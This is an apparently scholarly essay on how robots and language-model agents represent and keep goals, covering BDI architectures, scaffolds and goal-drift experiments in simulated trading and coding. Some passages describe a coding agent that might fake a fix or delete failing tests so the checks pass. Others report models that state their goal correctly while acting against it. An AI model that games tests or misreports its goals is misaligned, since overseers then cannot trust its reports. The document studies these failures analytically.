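The early Roomba is the strongest evidence that a robot can act purposefully and competently outside a laboratory without representing its goal. It worked in a very large number of homes that its designers had never seen. iRobot later added maps, which the first models lacked. The Roomba 980 of 2015 built one with a camera, which made it more efficient because it could clean in rows and, after recharging, return to where it had stopped. From 2018, the i7 kept a floor plan on which owners could name rooms, so they could give the robot a new target, such as the kitchen.

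### Language models above learned controllers

Programmers wrote the skills and packages for 1990s robots by hand. By 2025, several companies were training neural networks to do both jobs. The upper part is usually a model trained on large amounts of text and images, and the lower part turns camera images and an instruction into movement.

Google DeepMind released a pair of models of this kind in September 2025. The upper one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, reads the user's request, can look things up on the web, and writes out the steps. It passes each step as a sentence to Gemini Robotics 1.5, which controls the arms and can also write brief notes on its next movement before making it. In one demonstration, a user asked a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The task is representation-hungry by Clark and Toribio's definition, because what counts as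 recyclable varies from city to city and recyclable objects needn't look alike.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, put both levels into one network. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, takes camera images and a request such as "clean the kitchen" and writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate. The same network then produces about a second of movement for that subtask. The company tested it in homes outside its training data, where it put dishes in sinks and made beds.

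π0.5 keeps the request but has little memory of what it has done. It chooses each subtask mainly from what the cameras show, much as the second Tower of Hanoi program checked the pegs before each move. If someone takes the plate back out of the sink, the robot can see that and deal with it again. If someone puts a dirty plate in a closed cupboard, the robot has no way of knowing. Physical Intelligence named richer memory as one of the things it wanted to add.

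In February 2025, Figure, which makes humanoid robots, introduced a control system called Helix. A large model interprets the images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It sends a list of numbers, rather than a sentence, to a much smaller network, which directs the upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026, Helix 02 added a third network below these two to handle balance and contact a thousand times a second. Figure showed a robot using it to walk around a kitchen and empty and reload a dishwasher for about four minutes without help. Helix 02 has three levels, as some earlier robots did, but its engineers trained all of them.

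| System | Whole job | Next step | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3T | Goals in the planner | Success condition in the sequencer | Settings passed to hand-written skills |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Request and list of steps, in text | A sentence | Motor commands, sometimes after a written note |
| π0.5 | Request in text | A phrase the network writes itself | Target positions for about the next second |
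| Helix | Request in text | A list of numbers that nobody can simply read | Target positions for wrists, fingers, torso and head |

The last column also contains represented goals, of the kind a thermostat has. A target position for a wrist represents an outcome, and a simple feedback controller corrects the difference between the target and the actual position. Such goals are easy to implement and almost unavoidable in a machine with motors. The levels differ in how much of the job a goal covers and how long the robot keeps it.

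The middle column is harder to classify. Changing the sentence that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 passes down should change what the arms do to match the new wording, so the sentence does well on the fifth test for a represented goal. Helix's list of numbers plays a similar part, since different instructions produce different lists and different movements. But the list mixes the instruction with information about the scene, and it has no obvious place where an engineer could change "cup" to "plate", so the engineer would normally change the instruction at the top.

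### Needed, or only convenient?

By the end of the 1990s, many designers who had started from opposite positions were using similar parts. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* (2000), Bryson reviewed behavior-based robots, layered systems, BDI agents, and two architectures modeled on human thought, Soar and ACT-R. Bryson argued that when practical use pushes separate communities towards the same features, this is strong evidence that the features are useful.

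The features Bryson identified were modules, an ordered hierarchy for choosing among actions, and a parallel process that watches the surroundings for anything urgent. They include neither a stored goal nor a planner. A robot can use a fixed order of priorities to choose among actions without representing an outcome. In *The Previous State of the Art* (2005), Bryson described the field as dominated by three-layer hybrids but listed deliberative planning as optional. In *Behavior-Oriented Design (BOD)*, a section of the same work, she argued that these hybrids trivialize the behavior modules, because developers restrict what a module can do to make it easier to coordinate.

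The convergence was also less independent than it looks. Firby and Gat both helped describe 3T, and several groups used Firby's RAPs. Designers who share tools and colleagues tend to build similar robots whether or not the design is the best one. These designers were also mostly building robots to take orders. If customers want to choose the job, robots that can't be told what to do will be missing from the sample, however competent they are.

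In one sense, a robot that takes orders must store something. Suppose two identically built robots are in identical rooms. An hour ago, one robot's user asked for cans and the other's asked for bottles, and nobody wrote the requests down. For the robots to act differently now, their internal states must differ. That difference need not be a represented goal, since a switch like the one on Braitenberg's cart would be enough.

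The switch becomes impractical as the number of possible jobs grows. A robot that can put any of 100 objects in any of 50 places has 5,000 possible jobs. A designer could build 5,000 circuits and a switch with 5,000 positions, but it is far easier to build one program with a slot for the object and a slot for the place, which need only 150 entries in total. The contents of the two slots then stand for an outcome, and changing one of them changes the outcome in a predictable way. Kirsh had made this point about desires, which he thought a creature could assemble flexibly only if it represented them in separable parts. The slots are a convenience, but a general household robot would be impractical to build without them. A machine like the first Roomba doesn't need them because it has only one job.

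Being able to inspect a stored goal is a weaker reason for having one than it used to be. A supervisor can read a success condition or a sentence from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which helps when something goes wrong, but Figure gave up that advantage between Helix's levels and the robot still followed instructions. Reuse is a better reason, because a skill that takes its target from outside can serve many jobs, as Chip's skills did.

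The π0.5 experiments come closest to a direct test. Physical Intelligence compared the full system with several variants in household tasks. One variant was trained on the same data, including examples labeled with subtasks, but wrote no subtask while working and went straight from the request to movement. It performed second only to the full system. Much of the benefit of naming intermediate goals apparently came during training, and the robot could do without most of them afterwards. It still received the user's request at every step, and no variant was tested without it.

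## Where language-model agents keep their goals

A language-model agent receives its user's request again at every step, as the π0.5 robot did, because the model keeps no record of its own between steps. A language model is a trained network that takes in a text and continues it. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent by running a loop. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a text, called the *context*, that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of the tools and a transcript of everything so far. The model writes a message, which may include a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. In a simple agent, the loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, or when the agent reaches a limit on time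 or cost.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, sees nothing new in the shape of this loop. Textbook agents have long perceived, thought and acted in a cycle, and a language model is one of several techniques that can do the thinking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, define an agent as a rule, possibly with some randomness, that leads from its history to its next call:

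⟨o₀, x₁, o₁, …, xₜ, oₜ⟩ → xₜ₊₁

Each *x* is a tool call, and the *o* after it is what the agent observes as a result. The instruction is o₀, so in this definition the goal is the agent's first observation and has no separate component.

### A leap-day bug

A user might tell a coding agent that a program rejects the date 29 February 2024 and ask it to fix the problem without changing the tests.

| Turn | The model's message | What the scaffold does | Result added to the transcript |
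|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to run the tests | Runs them | 41 pass; the one for 29 February 2024 fails |
| 2 | Writes a task list: find the cause, fix it, test again | Stores the list | The list |
| 3 | Asks to read the date code | Reads the file | Code that gives every February 28 days |
| 4 | Gives February 29 days if the year is divisible by 4 | Edits the file | Confirmation |
| 5 | Asks to run the tests | Runs them | 41 pass; the program now wrongly accepts 29 February 1900 |
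| 6 | Excludes century years not divisible by 400 | Edits the file | Confirmation |
| 7 | Asks to run the tests | Runs them | All 42 pass |
| 8 | Reports the fix and asks for no tool | Ends the loop | Nothing |

The scaffold made none of the choices here. It carried out each request, stored the list and stopped when the requests stopped.

### The prompt, the scaffold and the network

The user's request is the most obvious place to look for this agent's goal. It represents an outcome, and a different request would have led to different actions. If the user had asked for an explanation of the bug and no changes, the same model, tools and scaffold could have handled it. The agent can be retargeted in this way to any job that the user can describe and the agent can do. Retargeting is less clean halfway through a run. By turn 4, the transcript also contains a task list and an edit made for the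 original request, so replacing the request alone leaves traces of the old goal, like the leftover activation in Maes's network. Users normally add a new message instead, and the model has to infer that it overrides the earlier one.

The scaffold can also hold goals, in task lists, plan files and similar records. These matter most in long runs. A context has a maximum length, so many scaffolds have the model replace older parts of the transcript with a summary before the context fills up. If the summary leaves out the condition about not changing the tests, the model will no longer receive that condition unless the scaffold has a separate copy and adds it back to the context. That copy is part of the agent, although it is stored outside the model.

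The network is the hardest place to inspect. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast traditional agents, whose programmers spelled out their beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose behavior comes from a combination of training, prompts, memory and tools. They point out that a model does not retain a new fact just because a user states it. If a user writes that Google has a new chief executive and asks for a welcome letter, the model will use the name, but the information won't carry over to the next user's conversation.

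Two people can use the same network at the same moment, one to fix a program that handles dates and the other to write a wedding speech. The network's *weights*, the numbers set by training, are identical for both, so the difference between the two goals has to come from the contexts. The weights supply more general tendencies, such as when to run a test and what to accept as a fix. During each call, the network also computes temporary values from the context. Some of these may represent an outcome, such as all 42 tests passing, but we can't tell whether they do by reading the transcript.

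### The belief-desire-intention reading

Many researchers describe language-model agents in BDI terms. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) treats an agent's memory as its beliefs, its goals and constraints as its desires, and its active plans and tool calls as its intentions. On this reading, the leap-day agent's beliefs are in the transcript, its desire is the user's request, and its intention is the task list it adopted in turn 2. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) even includes agents whose designers never mention beliefs, because a written description of the world is easy to map onto a belief base.

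A transcript used as a belief base keeps outdated facts, though. After turn 4, it contains both the old code for February and the edit that replaced it. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) would have deleted the old fact from its database, but the model has to work out each time which version is current.

Agiollo and Omicini also repeat a warning by Alessandro Ricci and colleagues that developers are starting to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary. They accept that this may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, but think it weakens the engineering of larger ones. This argument, like Rao and Georgeff's for storing the three separately, concerns how easily people can build and check a system, and does not settle whether the system performs better.

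A BDI interpreter also deletes goals that the agent cannot achieve. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether language-model systems can recognize such goals. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model with STRIPS-like preconditions and effects. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The systems recognized this in fewer than 10 percent of episodes, although they almost never gave up on a solvable task. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now old, so the best current models may do better.

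Even a single-minded agent will keep going if it never notices that its goal is impossible, so this apparent blind commitment may be a fault in the agent's beliefs.

### Storing an intention and enforcing it

The BDI reading is weakest for intentions, because a BDI interpreter enforces them and the leap-day agent's scaffold did not. The agent could have ignored its task list from turn 3 onwards without the scaffold flagging or stopping it.

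*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) is a review centered on this difference. It compares ten older architectures, including BDI, with eight families of agent software and 42 recent systems, and grades how deeply the newer systems implement each older mechanism. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Grade | What it requires | A task list that would earn it |
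|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The developer calls part of the prompt a plan |
| D1 | A similar operation that the software can call | The model can call a planning tool that stores nothing |
| D2 | An explicit stored state | The scaffold stores the list and shows it to the model |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the software act on that state | The scaffold refuses to end the run while an item is open |
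| D4 | Experience that changes later control | The scaffold learns from past runs when to reopen a list |

Fan and Lan give a stored intention record as an example of D2. They argue that such a record often falls short of D3 because it lacks authority, meaning that the software stores it but gives it no power over what happens next. They make the same point about handoffs, in which one agent passes a task to another. The second agent has a commitment in the BDI sense only if the software records, along with the task, why it is still active and which events allow the agent to suspend or abandon it. A further complication is that when a plan is stored in ordinary language, its meaning depends on how the model interprets it in a later call.

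Several research systems reached grade D3 for intentions. But Fan and Lan found none that had rules for continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning a commitment and could also change methods without quietly changing the goal. The grades are provisional because they come from one coder, and Fan and Lan don't claim that a higher grade makes an agent work better.

A list at D2 can still be a represented goal. If the model reads the list and chooses different actions because of it, the list represents an outcome and helps bring it about, even though it doesn't bind the agent. Binding the agent takes more than adding one rule. A scaffold can refuse to stop while an item is open, but if the model ticks off the items, the rule works only when the model reports accurately. A scaffold that runs the tests itself avoids this problem, but the model could then satisfy it by deleting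 the failing test, so the developer would also have to make the test files read-only.

### A virtual child with rules for its goals

Lilobot, which Fan and Lan place at D3, is a program for training volunteers at the Dutch child helpline De Kindertelefoon. The trainee chats with Lilobot, which plays a child who is being bullied at school. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to an existing version that ran entirely on BDI rules. The trainee is supposed to build rapport, clarify the child's story, agree on a goal, work towards it and wrap up. If the trainee skips ahead, the child may leave the chat.

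The model first classifies what the trainee writes. The software compares the message with more than 2,000 labeled examples and puts the closest ones in a prompt. The model then picks the type of message that fits best, or outputs that none fits. If the trainee asks how the bullying makes the child feel, for example, the model classifies the message as a question about feelings.

The rules then update the child's beliefs. For example, a question about feelings strengthens its belief that it can trust the trainee. The beliefs are tied to desires, such as wanting the trainee to call the school, and to intentions. The rules use the updated state to select a response, which comes with four sample wordings. The model then writes a similar reply, using a prompt that contains the samples, the child's character and its current goal.

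Only the rules can adopt or drop a goal in this design. The model can influence goals indirectly, since a wrong classification would trigger the wrong rule. In a small check with 12 messages, the model found all 14 of the message types they contained, while the older software found 12 and the median human coder found 13.

If a message fits no type, the model answers the trainee directly, bypassing the rules. This keeps the conversation going, but what the child says can then differ from what the program has stored. For example, a trainee might suggest, in an unexpected way, that the child talk to an aunt instead of having someone call the school. The model could have the child agree, but the desire for a call to the school would remain active, and the program would use it to reply to the next message it recognized.

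Al Owayyed and colleagues had 37 adults chat for 15 minutes with each version, and 26 preferred the one with the language model. Both versions used the BDI rules, so the result is evidence that the model's wording and comprehension helped. It can't show that the rules were needed, because nobody tested a version without them.

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, gave the model much more control. In their agent, which answers research questions, the model writes the desire, the intention, the plan and the condition for success. Outer code checks the result of each step and has the model make a new plan if a step fails. The code keeps the same intention until the condition is met or the agent has used up a fixed number of cycles. It has no rule for dropping an intention because it is impossible.

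The agent's loop usually ends when a named item exists in its records, which ordinary code can check without calling the model. When the agent was asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, the loop was set to end once a final answer was known. A wrong answer also meets that condition. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered about 0.00036 hours rather than the correct 17,000. The model can also end the loop at any step by writing "FINAL ANSWER" and a value.

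With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly in a single pass. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame bad web searches and poor choice of tools. They did not run the same model without the BDI loop, so the score is weak evidence of whether the loop helped.

| Agent | What sets the goal | What can end its pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Leap-day agent | The user's request; the model writes the task list | The model, by asking for no more tools |
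| Leap-day agent with compulsory tests | The same, plus the developer's rule about tests | The scaffold, once the tests pass or time runs out |
| Lilobot | The rules | The rules |
| Lawton and colleagues' agent | The model, from the user's question | Outer code, or the model by announcing an answer |

Other BDI hybrids differ in whether a model can change the agent's goals. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues have a model generate new plans for agents written in AgentSpeak(L), a BDI programming language, so the plan library can grow while the agent runs, but the model cannot change the goals. Robol and Giorgini, in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, add a module that works alongside the BDI loop and changes both the agent's code and its goals in response to experience.

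### The behavior-based reading

The leap-day run also resembles the behavior of Brooks's robots. The agent ran the tests to see what was wrong instead of working it out from a stored model of the program. Its task list did not mention century years. A failed test in turn 5 led to the edit in turn 6, much as a broken beam led Herbert to close its hand. Tendencies the model acquired in training, such as reading code after a test fails and testing again after an edit, could explain the whole run, with each triggered by the latest text in the context. The same model might well do the same things if given a failing test and only a vague request.

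But a language-model agent doesn't necessarily keep checking the world. In some of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, the agent had to act step by step. After each action it received only an acknowledgement, and it had to make a separate call to see the current state. Any action whose preconditions did not hold ended the episode. The agents acted far more often than they checked the state, and most of their failures came from these invalid actions. At best, they solved 40 percent of the solvable tasks, compared with 78 percent when systems wrote a complete plan in advance.

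Working step by step should not have been a handicap. An agent could have requested the task description, privately made the same complete plan, and carried it out within the limit on calls. Only the agent's own actions changed the world in these tests, so an agent that tracked them perfectly would not have needed to check the state of the world. These agents did not reliably plan this way or keep track of their actions. Coding tools make checking easier because a command that fails normally returns an error message without a separate request.

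Language models also differ from Brooks's robots in their internal structure. Connell could remove one of Herbert's hand-built behaviors and see what changed, but a developer can't remove a model's tendency to run tests in the same way. Brooks could add a layer without changing the others, whereas further training can alter weights that many abilities share. Brooks observed that neural networks tend to have uniform, richly connected units, while his finite state machines were all different and had few connections, especially between layers. He also didn't share the hope that representations would emerge in a network on their own.

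The largest difference between Herbert and the leap-day agent is language. An engineer had to rebuild some of Herbert's behaviors to give it another job, but a user can redirect the leap-day agent with a sentence, because its trained tendencies include responding to requests. The latest test result alone doesn't explain why the agent edited the date code and not the test.

### Goals that people can read

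The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the most optimistic case for goals stored as text in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argued that such an agent functions as though it had beliefs and desires, and makes and revises plans based on them. They thought these agents would be easier to control than systems that acquire their goals only through training, because the scaffold stores the agent's goals in ordinary language.

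They gave three reasons. A designer who trains a system by reward has to express what she wants as a number, and may get it wrong, but she can give a language agent its goal in words. A trained system may also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end, a program rewarded for reaching it may learn only to run right. A goal in words does not have to be inferred from examples. Finally, people can read the agent's goals and plans, which they can't do with the weights of a network.

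The objection is that a sentence in the context acts only through the network, and the network's other tendencies also affect what the agent does. Developers now often use rewards to train models on coding tasks, and passing tests is convenient to reward. The leap-day agent could have added a line that accepted 29 February 2024 and no other leap day. All 42 tests would have passed unchanged, and the user's request would still have been in the context word for word, so checking only the stored goal would not have revealed the problem.

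A defender could reply that a BDI agent's goal also does nothing by itself, since it needs an interpreter and a plan library. That is true, but a programmer wrote the PRS interpreter to look up plans for whatever goal is in the store. A language model learned to follow requests from the same training that gave it its other habits, and those habits can conflict with the request. The objection does not show that the network has a hidden goal of its own, since a habit of getting tests to pass could be an implicit purpose, like the float valve's.

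Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have good grounds for saying that the user's request is easy to read and change. Their first two reasons are weaker, because writing the goal in words shifts the problems of reward and training to the people who train the model. The stronger the competing habits are, the less the stored sentence controls, and only experiments can establish how much it does control.

### Several descriptions of one agent

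The two older schools disagreed about whole robots, but different levels of a coding agent can fit different schools' descriptions. The table describes the version in which the scaffold runs the tests itself and blocks any command that would edit them.

| Part of the agent | How it works | Closest older design |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that the run continues until the tests pass | The scaffold checks a stored condition and keeps the agent working | A BDI agent's intention |
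| Block on editing the tests | The scaffold stops the command, whatever the model was trying to do | Inhibition of a wire in a subsumption robot |
| Response to each test result | The latest output prompts the next edit | Herbert's chain of behaviors |
| The network | Many tendencies share the same weights | Neither |

The block resembles inhibition quite closely. While it is in place, the model can keep proposing edits to the tests, just as an inhibited obstacle detector keeps computing turns, but the proposals have no effect.

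A developer who wants the agent to leave the tests alone can say so in the prompt, block changes to them in the scaffold, or train the model to comply. These measures fail in different circumstances. A summary can omit the written instruction, and training may not cover an unusual case. The block works in both situations, but it stops only the commands its author thought of. It would have let through the line of code that accepted 29 February 2024 and no other leap day.

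## What experiments on language-model agents show

Researchers can measure how strongly a goal stored as text controls an agent by giving the agent reasons to depart from it. They call departure over time *goal drift*. In other experiments, they add or remove a separate record of the agent's goals, or look for a goal in the numerical values the network computes.

### Trading shares under pressure

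Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, sets one goal, such as maximizing profit. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives money, prices and forecasts, and buys or sells shares. Some shares suit investors who want profit and others suit those who want low carbon emissions, so the agent can't serve both goals at once. The agent also sees news articles and emails that contain arguments for the other goal but no instructions to adopt it.

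The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent puts 80 percent of its available money into the right group without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score covers inaction, such as failing to sell shares that served an earlier goal. Both scores depend only on what the agent buys and holds. Arike and colleagues cite Dennett's intentional stance to support this approach and make no claims about the agent's internal states.

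The experiment used four models that are now old. When the system prompt simply stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue the other goal first and switch back by itself once the fund reached a target. Most agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but it sometimes kept a few it should have sold.

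When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. This suggests that the tens of thousands of words between the instruction and the latest decision were not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier behavior, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that imitates the random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

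Failures in a longer simulation were also not clearly linked to the amount of text. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. In some runs, every model got stuck in a loop, whether or not its context was nearly full, and it rarely recovered.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

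Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test between December 2025 and February 2026. Their score depends on the current state of the portfolio, so an agent that drifts and then corrects itself can return to zero. If *S* is the money in shares that serve the stated goal, *M* the money in the other group and *T* the total, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T.

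For a fully invested portfolio, this score is the fraction of the money in the wrong group. An agent with $8 million in the right shares and $2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

All the models except GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the 2025 study, showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then had each of the other models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more quarters. The system prompt still contained the original goal, but the transcript now included 30 quarters of decisions in which GPT-4o-mini increasingly ignored it. Several models that had not drifted under pressure from the news articles and emails continued GPT-4o-mini's drift.

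In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the experimenters edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead. The table summarizes the results. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | Pressure alone | After GPT-4o-mini's run | After the goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | No drift | Kept to the stated goal | Adopted the new goal |
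| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No drift | Usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No drift | Adopted the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No drift | Usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No drift | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
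| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal |

The middle column shows a weakness that did not appear under ordinary pressure. In 2025, the goals that agents stated at the end of a run matched their drift scores fairly well. Some newer models, however, could name the right goal and still not act on it, so asking an agent about its goal is not a reliable check for drift.

In a version with a planned change of goal after 32 quarters, part of the problem was that models put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they had bought earlier. Suppose an agent receives $10 million a quarter, spends 32 quarters buying low-emission shares and ten buying profitable ones, and never sells. If prices stay the same, $320 million of its $420 million portfolio is still in low-emission shares, a drift of about 0.76, even though every purchase since the change was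 correct. In one run, Qwen3-235B identified two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then decided not to sell them because it had no explicit order to, although the system prompt had told it to move existing investments too.

GPT-5-mini fell short after taking over GPT-4o-mini's run when the prompt left out the clarifying sentence about existing investments, but did consistently well when the prompt included it. The sentence made little difference for the other models, so ambiguity in the prompt explains some of the measured drift but not most of it.

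### Changing the goal in the prompt

A direct test of retargeting is to edit the system prompt halfway through a run while leaving the old transcript in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, even though the only goal now in their system prompt was to minimize emissions.

No message announced the edit, so the model's past trades now looked like mistakes. In one run, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate", and it sold its polluting shares. This problem doesn't arise with a thermostat, because turning the dial leaves no record of the old setting. A language-model agent also uses its transcript as evidence about what to do, and some models continued the pattern of 15 consistent quarters instead of following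 the instruction.

The experiment probably makes retargeting look harder than it usually is. Users normally announce a change of plan, and the simulation also included emails supporting the old goal. But a model would be in much the same position if a scaffold updated its goal without explaining the change.

Success on one of these tests did not predict success on another. When a user message contradicted the system prompt from the start, both Gemini versions usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the system prompt itself changed. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over the user more often than the Gemini versions did, but it inherited drift more readily. Describing any of these models as simply having a strong or weak hold on its goal would therefore be misleading.

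The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini in this task returned to the stated goal, and after ordinary pressure only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. Low drift is not always desirable, since many people would prefer an agent that refused to rank patients by insurance.

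Coding agents drifted in a similar way in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). The agents had to add features to a program while obeying a constraint in the system prompt, and they were more likely to break some constraints than others. The study identifies three likely factors: how well the constraint fits the values a model learned in training, pressure from the environment, and the amount of accumulated context. The first factor supports the objection to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that a readable goal has to compete with tendencies nobody can read.

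### Keeping a list of what the user still wants

If an old transcript can distract an agent from its goal, a scaffold might help by keeping a separate, current record. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), using tasks such as coding, math problems and database queries. A simulated user reveals each task gradually, replaces some requirements and withdraws others. Their program, StateForge, uses a language model to maintain a list of the requirements that still apply.

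| The user asks the agent to | Requirements that still apply |
|---|---|
| Write a program that sorts customers by surname | Sort by surname |
| Put them in reverse order | Sort by surname; reverse order |
| Sort by city instead | Sort by city; reverse order |
| Forget the reverse order | Sort by city |

The transcript contains all four messages, including two outdated requirements. StateForge deletes those requirements from its list, along with any conclusions the agent had drawn from them, and puts the list just before the user's latest message. In BDI terms, it drops goals that the user no longer has.

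Without such help, every model tested did worse when the user changed their mind. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved between 58 and 64 percent of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18 to 26 percent in the hardest dialogues. The length of the conversations was not the main cause, since Qwen3.5-122B had a mean score of 0.734 in dialogues of the same length in which the user never changed anything, compared with 0.469 in those with changes.

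The main comparison used 125 tasks of medium difficulty and the same Qwen model.

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The dialogue | 0.367 |
| The dialogue, shortened by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The dialogue, shortened by another compression method | 0.392 |
| The dialogue and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The dialogue and a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |

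StateForge's list raised the model's score from 0.367 to 0.467. The model scored 0.778 when it didn't have to follow the dialogue, so the list recovered about 24 percent of the loss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement is 0.03 to 0.17, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Summaries helped little, if at all. A summary can keep both "surname" and "city", so the model still has to determine which is current.

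Even a perfect list recovered less than half the loss. The model's input still included the whole dialogue, and the old requirements apparently continued to influence its answers. The one-message condition approximates a scaffold that deletes the dialogue and keeps only an accurate list. Its much higher score suggests that removing outdated text may matter as much as adding a correct record, though a scaffold that deleted too much could lose something the user still wanted.

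The experiments don't establish that a structured list is better than an ordinary reminder. In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the model plain recaps that used the same number of model calls as StateForge and about as much text. One kind of recap scored 0.441 and another 0.403, while StateForge scored 0.428. With 125 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with live tools, having the user restate the final request at the end removed the loss entirely.

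The record does not have to be in the scaffold either. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model to update the requirements in its own written reasoning, and its score on the changing dialogues rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without any external program. Its score on single-message tasks fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718. A model can therefore be trained to keep a goal current by working it out afresh, as an alternative to using a stored list.

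### Removing an agent's commitments

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests an agent that plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Ordinary code keeps all the agent's records, and the language model can only propose goals, hypotheses and actions. One record, called the commitment store, is a plan that the code compiles and the acting part of the agent consults at each step. When Arjmandi removed the store and left everything else in place, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 1.

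Much of this apparently strong evidence for Bratman's view of intentions follows from the way Arjmandi measures abandonment. An agent with no commitment store has no plan to abandon, so the software works out the plan that the complete system would have adopted, without showing it to the agent, and compares the agent's actions with it. If the hidden plan is to click on a blue square, the agent counts as abandoning it when it neither clicks anything nor acts on that square.

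An agent that has not received a plan can match it only by thinking of the same steps itself, and the score of 1 means that it almost never did. Random choices would have matched occasionally, so the agent must have been consistently doing something else. One possible reason is that a hidden step remains undone until the agent happens to perform it. If so, a single disagreement could be counted again at every move, and the 394 comparisons in one run would not be independent evidence.

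The measure was also defined in only two of the three runs without the store, because in the third the software had nothing to compile a plan from. All these runs used the same game. An agent can have an abandonment rate of 0 while following a useless plan, and no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs, with or without a commitment store, so the experiment cannot show that keeping to a plan helped.

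*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) makes a more informative comparison because it includes an agent that can read its plan but doesn't have to follow it. It tests four versions of language models that direct robots: one with no explicit plan, one with a temporary plan, one with a plan in lasting memory, and one with a lasting plan that also restricts which tools the model may call. The lasting plan gave the most consistent gains across models, and the restriction was important for long journeys with several stages. This is better evidence that written plans help, because the study measures success at the task rather than agreement with the plan. The results also suggest that Fan and Lan's distinction between storing an intention and enforcing it matters in practice, at least for long tasks.

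### Looking for a goal in the network

Experiments with prompts and records do not show whether the network itself represents a goal while it chooses an action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model had to reach a square marked G on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, drawn in text.

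The agent usually headed for G, but other objects could distract it. In one set of grids, the experimenters left a key but removed the door it opened. The agent still reached G in 98.9 percent of runs, but picked up the useless key in 17 percent. Three-quarters of its unnecessary moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67 percent of the time.

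Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door. In either case, the attraction to keys could be a habit rather than a second represented goal.

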